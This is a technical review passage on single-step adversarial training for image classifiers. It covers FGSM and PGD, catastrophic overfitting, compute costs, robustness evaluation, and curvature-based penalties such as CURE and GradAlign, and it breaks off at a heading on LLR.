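# Gradient alignment and local linearity regularizers for single-step adversarial training

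## Adversarial training, single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

An image classifier that labels nearly every ordinary photograph correctly can still mislabel a copy whose pixels differ too slightly for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Adversarial training, one of the most reliable defences against them, trains a model on inputs perturbed to raise its loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. It is slow because every image needs a new perturbation each time it is used.

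Single-step adversarial training takes less compute than multi-step training because it computes each perturbation from one gradient. But partway through training, the model may lose all its robustness within a single epoch (one pass through the training images), while the metrics practitioners normally watch hold steady or improve. Gradient alignment and local linearity regularizers are penalties added to the training loss. They are meant to prevent this collapse by keeping the loss close to a linear function of the input around each training image. They save compute only if the penalty takes less compute than the extra attack steps it replaces.

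### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that later work has kept:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the weights of the network, ℓ the loss and δ the perturbation; E is the average over the data. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation radius. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so papers write ε as a fraction of 255. The usual choice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. The allowed region around an image, called the L-infinity ball, is a box. For CIFAR-10 the box has 3,072 dimensions, because each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each.

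The inner maximization is an attack on the network, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the result of that attack. Finding the exact inner maximum is NP-hard, so all practical adversarial training uses an approximate attack. Mądry and colleagues justified training on the attacked image with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a smooth loss, the weight gradient at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. They acknowledged that real networks violate the theorem's assumptions, since common components are not differentiable everywhere and attacks find only approximate maxima, and relied instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. Both arguments depend on the attack landing near the maximum, because otherwise training minimizes the wrong quantity.

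### One gradient step or several

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It takes one step of size ε along the sign of the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y; θ))

The FGSM formula comes from replacing the loss with its first-order approximation, ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. Each pixel value contributes separately to the sum, so the approximation is largest when δᵢ is ε for positive gᵢ and −ε for negative gᵢ. This raises it by ε · Σ|gᵢ|, the maximum over the box. When the input gradient is the same everywhere in the box, a property called local linearity, the approximation is exact and FGSM returns the true worst perturbation. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion,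 2020) bases its account of single-step training on this property.

Without local linearity there is no such guarantee. Suppose the loss changes by t − 2t² at a fraction t of the way from the image to the FGSM corner. The slope at the start is 1, so the linear prediction is that the loss rises by 1 at the corner, but it actually falls by 1. The loss peaks a quarter of the way along, where it has risen by only 1/8. Training on the corner would then mean training on an input that is easier than the original image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such inputs abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few of them appear in single-step training before the collapse.

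FGSM's step is also poorly suited to a linear approximation because it always goes to a corner of the box, and the corners are the points in the box farthest from the image in Euclidean distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fixed the largest pixel change at 8/255, set the perturbation to zero on varying fractions of the pixels, and found that the linearization error (the gap between the real loss and its first-order prediction) depended heavily on the perturbation's remaining Euclidean length. The error was much larger along the FGSM direction than towards random corners.

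Projected gradient descent with k steps (PGD-k) deals with curvature by looking again. It starts at the image or at a random point in the box and repeats one update k times:

δ ← Π[ δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)) ]

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π clips every pixel change back into the range from −ε to ε. Because each step uses the gradient at the current point, the attack can adjust as the gradient changes. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2/255. To check whether PGD misses much higher losses, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledged that higher maxima that gradient methods cannot reach may still exist.

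Between the two lies FGSM with a random start. It draws a random point η uniformly from the box, takes one step of size α from there, and clips:

δ = Π[ η + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x + η, y; θ)) ]

### Catastrophic overfitting

Mądry and colleagues noticed in 2017 that networks trained with FGSM at a large radius became robust only to FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that this failure happens suddenly, and they named it catastrophic overfitting. During single-step training, robustness to multi-step attacks collapses while accuracy against the single-step attack jumps.

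Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a clear case of catastrophic overfitting when they trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tracked it on the test images. For most of the run FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, with the average loss under PGD never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy of it, dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The gradient at the image had become nearly perpendicular to the gradient a short distance away, so its sign carried almost no information about where in the box the loss was high.

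Epoch-by-epoch curves cannot show whether gradient alignment falls before FGSM and PGD accuracy diverge. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tracked an FGSM run batch by batch and saw gradient alignment start to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the two accuracies visibly diverged. That order is consistent with nonlinearity causing the collapse but does not prove it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, so monitoring only clean accuracy would have missed the collapse.

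Teymourian and colleagues also tested a collapsed model, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of other sizes. The model failed against steps of 2/255 but resisted steps of 6/255. When the steps went against the gradient sign, accuracy was high at 2/255 and dropped sharply at 6/255. Along the direction used in training, the loss was low where the training attack landed and high between that point and the clean input.

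Catastrophic overfitting does not require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at ε = 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a filter like this in deep networks, so the small network illustrates catastrophic overfitting more than it explains the cause in deep ones.

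Catastrophic overfitting depends heavily on the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10, all the methods in their comparison performed about equally up to 6/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. Multi-step attacks do not always prevent collapse. PGD-2 training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 averaged 9.92% robust accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed but not others.

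Wong and colleagues offered the random start as a cure. Their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, all under an attack of 50 PGD steps with 10 restarts, show how narrow the working range is:

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
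| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

One hypothesis is that a random start helps by giving the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training perturbation to a corner of the box, which removes the variety, and robust accuracy barely changed (50.64% against 50.48%). Their own explanation is better supported. A random start followed by clipping shortens the perturbation, and a shorter perturbation is less affected by the curvature of the loss. With the recommended α of 10/255, the perturbation is about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with a 7/255 step reached 45.35% robust accuracy without a random start, against 45.60% for the random-start method, with both runs stopped early to avoid catastrophic overfitting.

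The random start therefore delays the collapse and slightly increases the radius at which training works, but robust accuracy still fell to 0% at ε = 10/255. At a fixed radius, longer training undoes the benefit. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start moved the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Stopping just before the collapse also avoids it, but the resulting model is less accurate. When Wong and colleagues did this with plain FGSM training, robust accuracy was 38.86% and clean accuracy fell to 71.14%.

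### What a training step costs

A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass applies the chain rule in reverse to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights or the input. Compute is usually measured in units of one forward and one backward pass. Standard training uses one unit per batch. FGSM training uses two, one to compute the input gradient for the attack and one to compute the weight gradient at the perturbed images, so Wong and colleagues equate an epoch of FGSM training with two epochs of standard training. PGD-k training uses k units for the attack and one for the weight update, so PGD-2 uses 3 units, PGD-7 uses 8 and PGD-10 uses 11.

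These counts limit how many passes a penalty can add before single-step training loses its advantage. A single-step method uses nine fewer passes per batch than PGD-10 but only one fewer than PGD-2. If a penalty adds two ordinary passes per batch, FGSM training uses more passes than PGD-2, so whether it appears to save computation can depend on which multi-step method it is compared with. Actual running times follow the counts only loosely.

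Penalties that depend on the input gradient, such as one that grows when the gradients at two nearby points disagree, slow training partly because they require double backpropagation. Training needs the penalty's derivative with respect to the weights, but the input gradient is itself the output of a backward pass, so the software must record that pass and differentiate through it. This involves the mixed second derivatives ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x. The software never builds the whole matrix, but the extra work takes time and the recorded pass takes memory. FGSM also uses an input gradient, but it avoids double backpropagation because the weight update treats the perturbation as a constant. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that adding their penalty, GradAlign, makes FGSM training take roughly three times as long, which they attribute to double backpropagation.

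### Testing a robust model

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper bound on real robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. The wide ResNet that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in its training and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The choice of attack changes a healthy model's score by some points, and it matters far more for a collapsed model. The epoch-23 network scored 86.7% under its own training attack but had no robustness. Adding a few steps to the attack is not enough to reveal the collapse. In Pan's run, the collapsed model still scored 86% under PGD with three steps of 2/255, while ten steps broke it.

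Much of the literature on single-step training reports PGD-50-10, an attack with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, in which an image counts as robust only if it survives every restart. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a step size of ε/4 and tested on 1,000 random images. With a sample of that size, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a one-point difference between two methods could be due to sampling error.

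Even a long PGD attack can overestimate robustness if the network has gradient masking, meaning that its gradients are too flat or too erratic to guide an attack although adversarial examples exist. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, guards against this with four attacks and no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the last, called Square, searches at random without using gradients. For FGSM training with a random start at 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found an ordinary gap, with robust accuracy of 45.10% under PGD-50-10 and 42.80% under AutoAttack. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast methods with one architecture and one training schedule. They found a far larger gap for SSAT, a single-step method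 from 2021, which had 51.46% robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 38.33% under AutoAttack.

A training run that collapses can still get a respectable benchmark score if the tested weights were saved before the collapse. Pan and Yao's benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out validation images, and its plain FGSM baseline scores 37.28% under AutoAttack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the final weights of the same kind of training and got 0.02% under PGD-50-10. The two training recipes also differ in other ways, but Pan saw plain FGSM training under the benchmark's protocol collapse between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds.

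## How nonlinearity near a training point is measured

FGSM is reliable only where the loss is locally linear, so practitioners need to measure how far the loss is from linear, either to monitor training or to build a penalty. The main penalties are based on four measures: linearization error, gradient difference, gradient alignment, and the mixture gap, which compares the loss at a mixture of two points with the mixture of their losses. All four depend on curvature, but they can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

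### The second-order expansion

Near an image x, a smooth loss is approximately quadratic in the perturbation δ:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

As before, g is the input gradient, and gᵀδ is the sum that FGSM maximizes. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. On CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 rows and columns. (Andriushchenko and Flammarion print the expansion without the factor ½, which does not affect their argument.) Differentiating both sides with respect to δ gives the gradient at the perturbed point:

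∇ℓ(x + δ) ≈ g + Hδ

When H is zero, the gradient does not change and the loss is linear. Otherwise the eigenvalues of H give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The loss bends upwards along directions with positive eigenvalues and downwards along those with negative ones. The size of the quadratic term is at most ½|λ|·‖δ‖², where λ is the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Curvature therefore matters most for long perturbations. With pixel values scaled to [0, 1] and ε = 8/255, every corner of the CIFAR-10 box has a squared length of about 3.0, while a random point in the box averages about 1.0.

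### Linearization error

Linearization error is the most direct of the four. Subtracting the linear terms from the expansion shows what it amounts to for a quadratic loss:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − gᵀδ| ≈ ½ |δᵀHδ|

The value depends on which δ one picks. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, take the largest value anywhere in the box and write it γ(ε, x). This worst case limits what any attack can achieve, because every δ in the box satisfies

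|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |gᵀδ| + γ(ε, x)

The inequality follows without a Taylor expansion, because the change in loss is the linear part plus the error, and the error never exceeds γ. If both terms on the right are small, no perturbation in the box can change the loss much. This is the reasoning behind the LLR penalty.

Finding γ requires a search much like the inner maximization of adversarial training. Qin and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD on the linearization error instead of on the loss. They did this throughout the training of wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using training attacks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 PGD steps. γ was on the order of 10 when the training attack used one or two steps, and on the order of 0.1 when it used four or more. For comparison, the usual classification loss, cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class),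 is about 2.3 for a ten-class model that guesses uniformly, so an error of 10 means that the linear prediction was useless somewhere in the box.

### Gradient difference

Curvature also appears as a change in the gradient between two points. By the expansion of the gradient, the squared length of that change is

‖∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ ‖Hδ‖²

Dividing the change by the distance between the points gives a finite-difference estimate of H times a direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, write it for a direction z and a step h:

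Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h

This takes two gradients, whereas building the whole Hessian H the same way would take more than 3,000. If z is a random vector with independent standard normal entries, the average of ‖Hz‖² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, so upward and downward curvature both increase it.

Random directions are an inefficient way to find curvature if only a few eigenvalues of the Hessian are large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet-18 classifiers at 100 test images. They also found that the input gradient points towards the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average absolute cosine between the two was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after some extra epochs of training on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Their penalty, CURE, therefore measures the gradient difference along a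 direction taken from the gradient instead of averaging over random directions.

### Gradient alignment

Gradient alignment compares the same two gradients but keeps only the angle between them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define it as the average of

cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) )

over images x and random points η drawn uniformly from the box. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Their penalty, GradAlign, is one minus this cosine.

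The link to the Hessian comes from a right triangle. The new gradient is g + Hη. Split Hη into a part along g and a part perpendicular to g, and write the perpendicular part (Hη)⊥. The part along g only lengthens or shortens the gradient, while the perpendicular part turns it. If Hη is short compared with g, the angle of the turn is about ‖(Hη)⊥‖ / ‖g‖. For a small angle φ, 1 − cos φ is about ½φ², so

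1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ) ≈ ½ ‖(Hη)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

Teymourian and colleagues prove this for a short step in any direction, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the step size. They apply it to GradAlign and to their own cosine, which they measure along the attack. Gradient alignment differs from the gradient difference because it divides by ‖g‖², so the same change in the gradient counts for more where the gradient norm is small.

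### The mixture gap

Linearity also has a definition without any gradients. A function is linear on a region if its value at every mixture of two points equals the same mixture of its values at those points. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, turned this into a measure. They draw two random points a and b from the box around the image and a random weight α between 0 and 1, form c = (1 − α)a + αb, and compute

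ℓ(c) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b)

Their penalty, ELLE, squares this gap. It needs three forward passes and no input gradient.

Expanding around c shows how the gap depends on curvature. Let d = b − a, so that a = c − αd and b = c + (1 − α)d, and take g and H at c. Then

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ(c) − α gᵀd + ½α² dᵀHd

ℓ(b) ≈ ℓ(c) + (1 − α) gᵀd + ½(1 − α)² dᵀHd

In the weighted sum (1 − α)ℓ(a) + αℓ(b), the gradient terms cancel because both are α(1 − α)gᵀd with opposite signs. The curvature terms add up to ½α(1 − α)[α + (1 − α)] dᵀHd = ½α(1 − α) dᵀHd. The gap is therefore −½α(1 − α) dᵀHd, which is exact for a quadratic loss. For other smooth losses, Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that the remaining error grows with the cube of the distance between the two points.

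In this formula α affects the gap only through the factor α(1 − α), so for a quadratic loss the choice of α only rescales the measure. Fixing α at ½ would make the average squared gap 1.875 times as large as drawing α at random. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this on a network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 until it collapsed. They also tried averaging over two sets of points and searching for the α with the largest gap. All the variants moved together before and after the collapse, differing only by a roughly constant factor.

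### A two-dimensional example

Take an image with only two pixel values, a perturbation radius of ε = 0.1 and a loss that changes by

δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − 20δ₂²

The loss gradient at the image is (1, 0.2). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to the corner (0.1, 0.1), where the linear approximation gives a loss increase of 0.12. The actual change is 0.1 + 0.02 − 0.2 = −0.08, so the attack lowers the loss. The best perturbation is (0.1, 0.005), which raises the loss by 0.1005.

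The linearization error at the FGSM corner is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2, the largest in the box. The gradient at that corner is (1, −3.8), so the squared gradient difference is 4² = 16 and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.24/4.01, or about 0.06. For the mixture gap, mixing the opposite corners (−0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) with α = ½ gives the image itself. The loss changes by −0.32 and −0.08 at the corners, an average of −0.2, and by 0 at the image, so the gap is 0.2 and its square is 0.04.

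The table compares these values with those for two altered versions of the loss. One multiplies the loss by 0.1, and the other changes the last term to +20δ₂², which reverses the curvature.

| | Original loss | Loss × 0.1 | Curvature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss change at the FGSM corner | −0.08 | −0.008 | 0.32 |
| Largest loss change in the box | 0.1005 | 0.01005 | 0.32 |
| Linearization error at the FGSM corner | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
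| Squared gradient difference | 16 | 0.16 | 16 |
| Cosine between the gradients | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Squared mixture gap, opposite corners | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The approximation for the cosine fails at this distance because Hη is about four times as long as g. It gives 7.4 for one minus the cosine, which can never exceed 2. At (0.01, 0.01), a tenth of the distance, it gives 0.074, close to the true value of 0.077. The formula shows what gradient alignment depends on, but it cannot predict the alignment in a network that has already collapsed.

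### Scale and confidence

Multiplying the loss by 0.1 does not help FGSM, which still picks the same bad corner of the perturbation set. Yet it reduces the linearization error by a factor of 10, and the squared gradient difference and squared mixture gap by a factor of 100. The cosine between gradients is the only one of these four measures that does not change.

A network can produce nearly the same change by becoming less confident. Multiplying all its logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities, by a small positive constant leaves the highest-scoring class the same for every input, so neither clean nor robust accuracy changes. However, the probabilities become more equal, and the loss becomes flatter around every image. A penalty on any of the three scale-dependent measures therefore favors low confidence as well as linearity. The ordinary training loss favors confident,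 correct predictions, so the outcome depends on the regularization strength λ, the weight of the penalty relative to the training loss.

Ignoring scale creates a different problem when the gradient is close to zero, since the direction of a tiny gradient carries little information. Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw this with GradAlign on CIFAR-10 at the very large radius of 26/255, where the network became a constant classifier with 10% accuracy under a strong penalty. A constant function is linear, so one minus the cosine should have been close to 0, but it rose to 1 during training. The mixture gap correctly went to 0, though a gap of 0 does not show that a network is useful.

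### Sign and direction

If the curvature in the example is reversed, the loss rises faster than predicted and the FGSM corner is the true maximum. Linearization error, gradient difference and mixture gap are unchanged, since each uses an absolute value or a square. The cosine at the FGSM corner improves, but its average over random points in the box is 0.52 in both cases. FGSM goes wrong when the loss bends downwards along the attack, and none of these measures, averaged over random points, isolates that case. Penalizing upward curvature may still be worthwhile, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that, for a quadratic loss, the smallest perturbation that pushes the loss over a given threshold tends to get shorter as the largest positive eigenvalue of the Hessian grows.

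The measures that use loss values can also miss curvature that cancels out. If H has entries 40 and −40 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then dᵀHd = 40d₁² − 40d₂², which is zero along the diagonals of the box. Linearization error and mixture gap are both zero in those directions, but a gradient difference would be large because it contains the whole vector Hδ. Random sampling reduces the problem, since most random pairs of points do not lie exactly along a diagonal. But in an image with thousands of pixel values, upward curvature in some directions can still offset downward curvature in others when they are summed in a single loss difference.

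Gradient alignment does not measure the part of Hη that lies along g. For example, suppose the loss change is δ₁ − 8δ₁² and does not depend on δ₂. At δ₁ = 0.05 the gradient is 80% shorter than at the training point but has the same direction, so the cosine is still 1. The loss peaks at δ₁ = 0.0625, and beyond that point the cosine is −1. Gradient alignment also does not measure how many gradient signs match, although FGSM uses only the signs. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient at (0.01, 0.01) is (1, −0.2). Half of its signs have flipped, but the cosine is 0.92 because the flipped entry is small.

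The measured nonlinearity also depends on where the second point lies. In the example, the average cosine is 0.52 at random points and 0.06 at the FGSM corner, while the average squared mixture gap is 0.0014 at random points and 0.04 between opposite corners. Teymourian and colleagues likewise found that gradient alignment at random points was often higher than the cosine measured along the attack. The difference disappeared during catastrophic overfitting, which suggests that the curvature had spread to almost all directions. Random points therefore seem to be enough to detect the collapse. This is supported by Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that gradient alignment was very highly correlated with the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations throughout their experiments. The measures may not react equally fast, though, since the mixture gap reacted later than gradient alignment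 in the run that Teymourian and colleagues followed batch by batch.

### Why ReLU networks need a finite distance

The derivations above assume a smooth loss, but most image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(z, 0) for an input z. Each unit is linear on either side of zero, with a kink at zero, so the network's logits are piecewise linear in the input. Their Hessian is zero away from the kinks, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, and does not exist at them.

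The Hessian of the loss is not zero, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits. But cross-entropy is convex, so within one linear piece of a ReLU network the loss can only curve upwards. If the whole FGSM step stayed inside one piece, the loss at the FGSM example would be at least as high as the linear prediction, so the attack could not lower the loss. When an FGSM example has a lower loss than the original image, the step must have crossed at least one kink, which the Hessian at the image does not capture.

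For example, a one-variable loss that changes by t − 2·max(t − 0.01, 0) rises with slope 1 up to t = 0.01 and then falls with slope −1. Its second derivative at t = 0 is zero. A finite difference of the slope with a step of 0.005 is also zero, because both points lie on the same linear piece. With a step of 0.1, the finite difference is (−1 − 1)/0.1 = −20, and the linearization error at that distance is 0.18. The step must be about as long as the attack's step to include the kinks that the attack will cross. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing a finite h, since the limit h → 0 may capture only very local variation that is irrelevant to attacks.

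Kinks in a ReLU network also change gradient alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion derived the effect for a network with a single convolutional filter, which is active on the image patches where its response is above zero. If the output weights all have the same size, the cosine is the number of patches active both with and without the noise, divided by the square root of the product of the two separate counts. For example, if 1 patch in 100 is active on the original image and stays active, and 50 are active once the noise is added, the cosine is 1/√50, or about 0.14. The noise-amplifying Laplace filter in their small network lowered gradient alignment in roughly this way. It was inactive on most patches of the original image, and tiny random noise switched it on for nearly half of them.

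Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth function with a similar shape, because they considered a smooth loss necessary for their penalty to be valid. Abad Rocamora and colleagues kept ReLU and acknowledged that curvature is undefined for it, so their link between the mixture gap and the Hessian strictly applies only to smooth networks. The gap itself is still defined for ReLU networks because it is computed from loss values at three separate points.

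## Early penalties on curvature and linearization error: CURE and LLR

CURE dates from 2018 and LLR from 2019, before Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed CURE, and Qin and colleagues proposed LLR, to replace adversarial training rather than repair its single-step form. Both methods compute the classification loss on clean images only, so any robustness has to come from a penalty on how the loss changes around those images. GradAlign later added such a penalty to FGSM training.

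### Low curvature as a cause of robustness

CURE grew out of an experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who took a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The eigenvalues of the input Hessian shrank sharply, and accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 4/255 rose from 0.2% to 56.9%. Accuracy under FGSM rose less, from 38.0% to 61.0%, so the gap between the two attacks fell from about 38 points to about 4. A small gap is expected when the loss is nearly linear, because one gradient step finds a perturbation almost as damaging as twenty.

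This measurement cannot show whether low curvature makes a network robust or merely accompanies robustness. The theoretical argument for a causal link is a bound on the length of r*, the shortest perturbation that fools the network, when the loss is exactly quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss needed for a misclassification, ν the largest eigenvalue of H (assumed not to be negative) and u its eigenvector, with length 1. Then

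(‖g‖/ν) · [√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1] ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · [√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1]

Over a distance α the loss rises by at most ‖g‖α + ½να², and the left-hand side is the α at which this equals c. With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the guaranteed distance is 1 for a linear loss, 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12. The two sides are equal when the gradient lies along u, as it nearly did for the fine-tuned network.

The bound also shrinks as ‖g‖ grows, so a steep loss is easy to attack no matter how linear it is. CURE has no term that limits the size of the gradient at the clean image.

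The experimental argument is more direct: penalize curvature, train on no adversarial examples at all, and see whether robustness follows.

### The CURE penalty

CURE minimizes

ℓ(x) + λ · ‖∇ₓℓ(x + hz) − ∇ₓℓ(x)‖²

over the weights. The penalty is the squared gradient difference along a single direction z, with the factor 1/h² from the finite-difference formula absorbed into λ. The direction is the one FGSM uses, scaled to length 1:

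z = sign(∇ₓℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ₓℓ(x))‖

Using the gradient itself gave almost identical results, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues preferred its sign because they were testing against attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

CURE fine-tunes a normally trained network for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The weight λ is 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for a wide residual network. Since z has length 1 and 3,072 entries of equal size, h = 1.5 moves each pixel value by about 0.027. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 6.9/255, slightly less than the attack radius. The paper states a range of 0 to 255, which would make the step about 300 times shorter than the attack. A range of 0 to 1 fits the paper's argument better, because CURE uses a finite h to capture changes at the scale of an attack.

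The finite difference avoids one order of differentiation but not double backpropagation. An exact penalty on ‖Hz‖² already contains second derivatives with respect to the input, so training on it needs third derivatives. The finite difference replaces Hz with two ordinary gradients. Write Δ for the difference between them. With z held constant, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights is

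2 · [∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x at x + hz − ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x at x] · Δ

The mixed second derivatives remain, so training still needs double backpropagation, here through two backward passes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for the penalty, compared with around ten for a strong adversary. This count omits the extra work of differentiating the penalty. They also compare 20 epochs of fine-tuning with adversarial training from scratch, which favours CURE unless a trained network is already available.

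### How robust CURE made its networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the adversarial training figures below from earlier papers, so the training recipes differ. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Network and data | Attack | CURE, clean | CURE, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD-20, 8/255 | 81.2% | 36.3% | 79.4% | 43.7% |
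| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD-20, 8/255 | 83.1% | 41.4% | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | PGD-10, 12/255 | 91.1% | 28.4% | 93% | 33% |

The abstract describes this robustness as on par with adversarial training, which is generous for gaps of 4 to 7 points. The body of the paper calls it "slightly worse" and suggests the gap may come from higher-order effects that a second-order penalty misses and from a poor choice of λ and h. Normally trained networks scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under the same attack, so penalizing curvature clearly produced robustness, though less than adversarial training does.

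The robustness also held up under several checks for gradient masking. On the wide network, PGD with 40 and with 100 steps both left 41.1% accuracy, barely below the 41.4% for 20 steps. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, was weaker and left 44.5%. If the robustness had come only from gradient masking, SPSA should have been stronger than PGD. Although the penalty covers only one direction per image, an estimate of the whole Hessian's size, averaged over 1,000 images, also fell during fine-tuning.

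*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) tests CURE with an added penalty on the gradient norm, which the original method lacks. This made the model more robust than CURE alone but reduced clean accuracy further.

### Penalizing the Hessian directly

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, tried to do without both the finite difference and the fixed direction. They worked with the margin f, the gap between the logit of the predicted class and the logit of a rival class, and proved that any perturbation that closes the gap satisfies

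‖δ‖ ≥ max over R > 0 of min{ R, f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ½R·K) }

Here K is the largest operator norm of the margin's Hessian within distance R of the image. The operator norm is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Unlike CURE, their objective penalizes both parts of the denominator, the gradient norm and the curvature. To make this practical, they assumed that K is close to the Hessian's operator norm at the image.

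Finding that norm requires searching for the vector v that the Hessian stretches most. Each step needs only a Hessian-vector product, which takes about as much compute as a backpropagation, and ten steps were enough. But the search runs separately for every rival class, so a ten-class problem requires 90 search steps per image for every weight update, compared with ten attack steps for PGD-10.

The evaluation covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two datasets of small greyscale images. Under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, the Hessian penalty beat a penalty on gradients alone, though on MNIST only for the larger perturbations. On Fashion-MNIST it did worse than adversarial training for all but the largest. Mustafa and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary, and it does not show whether the method could work on larger images.

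### LLR: a bound turned into a training objective

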